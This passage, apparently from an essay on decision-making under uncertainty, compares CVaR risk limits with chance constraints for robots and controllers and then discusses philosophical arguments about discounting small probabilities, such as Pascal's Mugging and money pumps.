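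Any coherent risk measure equals the expected cost under the worst distribution in some set. For CVaR at the 1% level, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 100. For plan A, the worst distribution raises the chance of losing 1,000,000 from 0.9% to 90%, so the expected cost is again 900,000.

A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore treats improbable gains and harms very differently. In the gamble, the worst 1% of cases all lose 100, so the planner rejects the gamble regardless of the chance of winning 10¹². In the shortcut, the one-in-a-billion loss raises CVaR to about 99,900, so the planner rejects the shortcut too. Adding a CVaR limit to an expected-utility objective, like adding a chance constraint, would not reduce the gamble's appeal.

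### What a tail average requires

CVaR needs a common scale for losses. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, which is a demanding assumption if the costs include injuries. They also grant that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. If every collision costs the same amount $c$ and has a probability of $p\le\alpha$, then CVaR is $cp/\alpha$, so limiting it also limits $p$.

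CVaR also depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per trip of causing a loss of 1,000,000. This adds 1,000 to its CVaR at the 1% level, but 10,000 test trips have a 90% chance of including no such loss. Unless the designer knows the largest possible loss, no number of trips can put an upper limit on CVaR.

A probability limit is easier to verify because an inspector only has to count violations. With a violation rate of 1%, 10,000 independent trips give an estimate of that rate with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, however severe the violations are. The inspector doesn't have to agree with the designer about how bad a collision is, but the count doesn't distinguish scratches from wrecks.

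CVaR limits can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a coin toss assigns a robot one of two tasks. One costs nothing, and the other is equally likely to cost 10, save 10 or save 100. Over the worst two-thirds of cases, each task has an average cost of zero, so a CVaR limit of zero permits both. Before the toss, however, the worst two-thirds of cases are those that cost 10 and those that cost nothing. Their average cost is 2.5, so the same limit forbids the assignment. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the mission. This restores consistency, but they acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

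Schießl and colleagues, whose 2026 controller uses indirect feedback with risk-averse limits, show how little the control problem itself has to change. If $z$ is the planned state, $e$ the real system's deviation from it, $\rho$ the risk measure and $g$ the position of a wall, translation invariance gives

$$\rho(z+e)\le g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z\le g-\rho(e).$$

The safety margin equals the risk of the deviation. The proofs that a permitted plan always exists and that the real system meets its limits don't require subadditivity, so they apply to both VaR and CVaR.

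With Gaussian errors and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, changing from VaR to CVaR at the 1% level increases the margin from 0.233 m to 0.267 m. A chance constraint with a limit of about 0.38% would give the same margin. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier comparison, the margin rises from 0.262 m to 0.404 m, so the choice matters more when extreme errors are common. But Schießl and colleagues note that exact CVaR values are usually difficult to obtain outside special cases, and suggest using random sampling or a cautious upper bound instead.

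Their limits measure severity by how far the state goes past its bound. This works for a room that gets too cold or a lake that overflows, because going further past the bound usually does more harm. It is a poor measure for collisions, where the damage depends more on speed and what the vehicle hits.

### Should small risks count at all?

The philosophical arguments for neglecting small probabilities concern harms as well as gains. Smith considers someone who would never sacrifice a life to prevent any number of mild headaches. If each headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this only by making a death infinitely bad. But an infinite harm stays infinite when multiplied by any nonzero probability, so this person could never drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Ignoring the small risk of a fatal accident solves the problem. Chance constraints apply the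 same solution in engineering. They limit the probability of a collision without giving collisions an infinite penalty, which would stop a vehicle from ever moving.

Smith's other argument is a version of Pascal's Mugging in which the stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets a wallet. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he means it and several billion people would die, refusing causes several deaths in expectation. A planner that minimizes CVaR at the 1% level would be even easier to extort, because it would count a hundred times as many expected deaths.

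Against these arguments, Smith describes a lottery in which an innocent person dies if someone draws the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the probability of death falls below any threshold, and below the risk of the drive to the pharmacy. Most people would still refuse to put anyone through the lottery to get cheaper painkillers, but a chance constraint that permits the drive also permits the lottery. Smith argues that the two differ because a death on the drive would require something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing, while drawing the marked ticket would be as normal as drawing any other. He proposes measuring risk partly by how abnormal an outcome would be. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss a mugger's promise but not the jackpot in a fair lottery, however improbable the jackpot is.

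Thresholds can also lead to inconsistent choices. In Cibinel's dilemma, a discounter (someone who discounts small probabilities) who avoids fanatical verdicts ends up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kosonen considers the Independence Money Pump, a related problem that is difficult for any discounter. It can arise as follows, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

1. An agent holds a ticket that has a 10% chance of becoming prize X, and is otherwise worthless. X is a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning 10 million.
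2. Someone offers to replace X with Y, a certain payment of 1, for a fee of 0.01. The overall chance of winning the 10 million is 1 in 50,000, so the agent ignores it and accepts.
3. If the ticket turns out to be good, the agent now compares Y with X directly. X has an expected value of 2,000, so the agent pays another 0.01 to swap back.

Whatever happens, the agent has paid and received nothing in return. It could avoid this by anticipating the last trade and refusing the first, but then it would no longer be choosing by the threshold alone. The same sequence of trades leads to the same result with an improbable loss in place of the prize.

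Another argument for counting small probabilities is that maximizing expected utility does best in the long run. Kosonen replies that this depends on which gambles come up. In the case of Satan's coin, refusing every time is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. For engineered systems, the argument is a reason to count harms that a single user could ignore, since small risks add up over a large fleet. But someone who takes a one-in-a-billion gamble a thousand times has only a one-in-a-million chance of ever winning. These two cases differ because of the number of repetitions, not because one outcome is bad and the other good.

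Instead of ignoring both improbable gains and improbable harms, or neither, one could set an upper limit on utility but no lower one. Improbable promises of vast gains would then carry little weight, while harms would count in full. The stranger's threat would still work, though. Kosonen also shows that if the value of a situation is the sum of everyone's well-being, limiting utility can lead to a choice that is better for nobody and worse for some people.

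A rule that ignores improbable gains but counts improbable harms also needs a baseline to distinguish the two. Suppose a satellite has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision that a maneuver would prevent. If the baseline is staying on course, the maneuver offers an improbable gain, which the rule ignores. If the baseline is a satellite that arrives safely, staying on course carries an improbable harm, which the rule counts. The decision and the probabilities are the same in both descriptions. A chance constraint avoids this ambiguity because its designer has to name the harmful event in advance.
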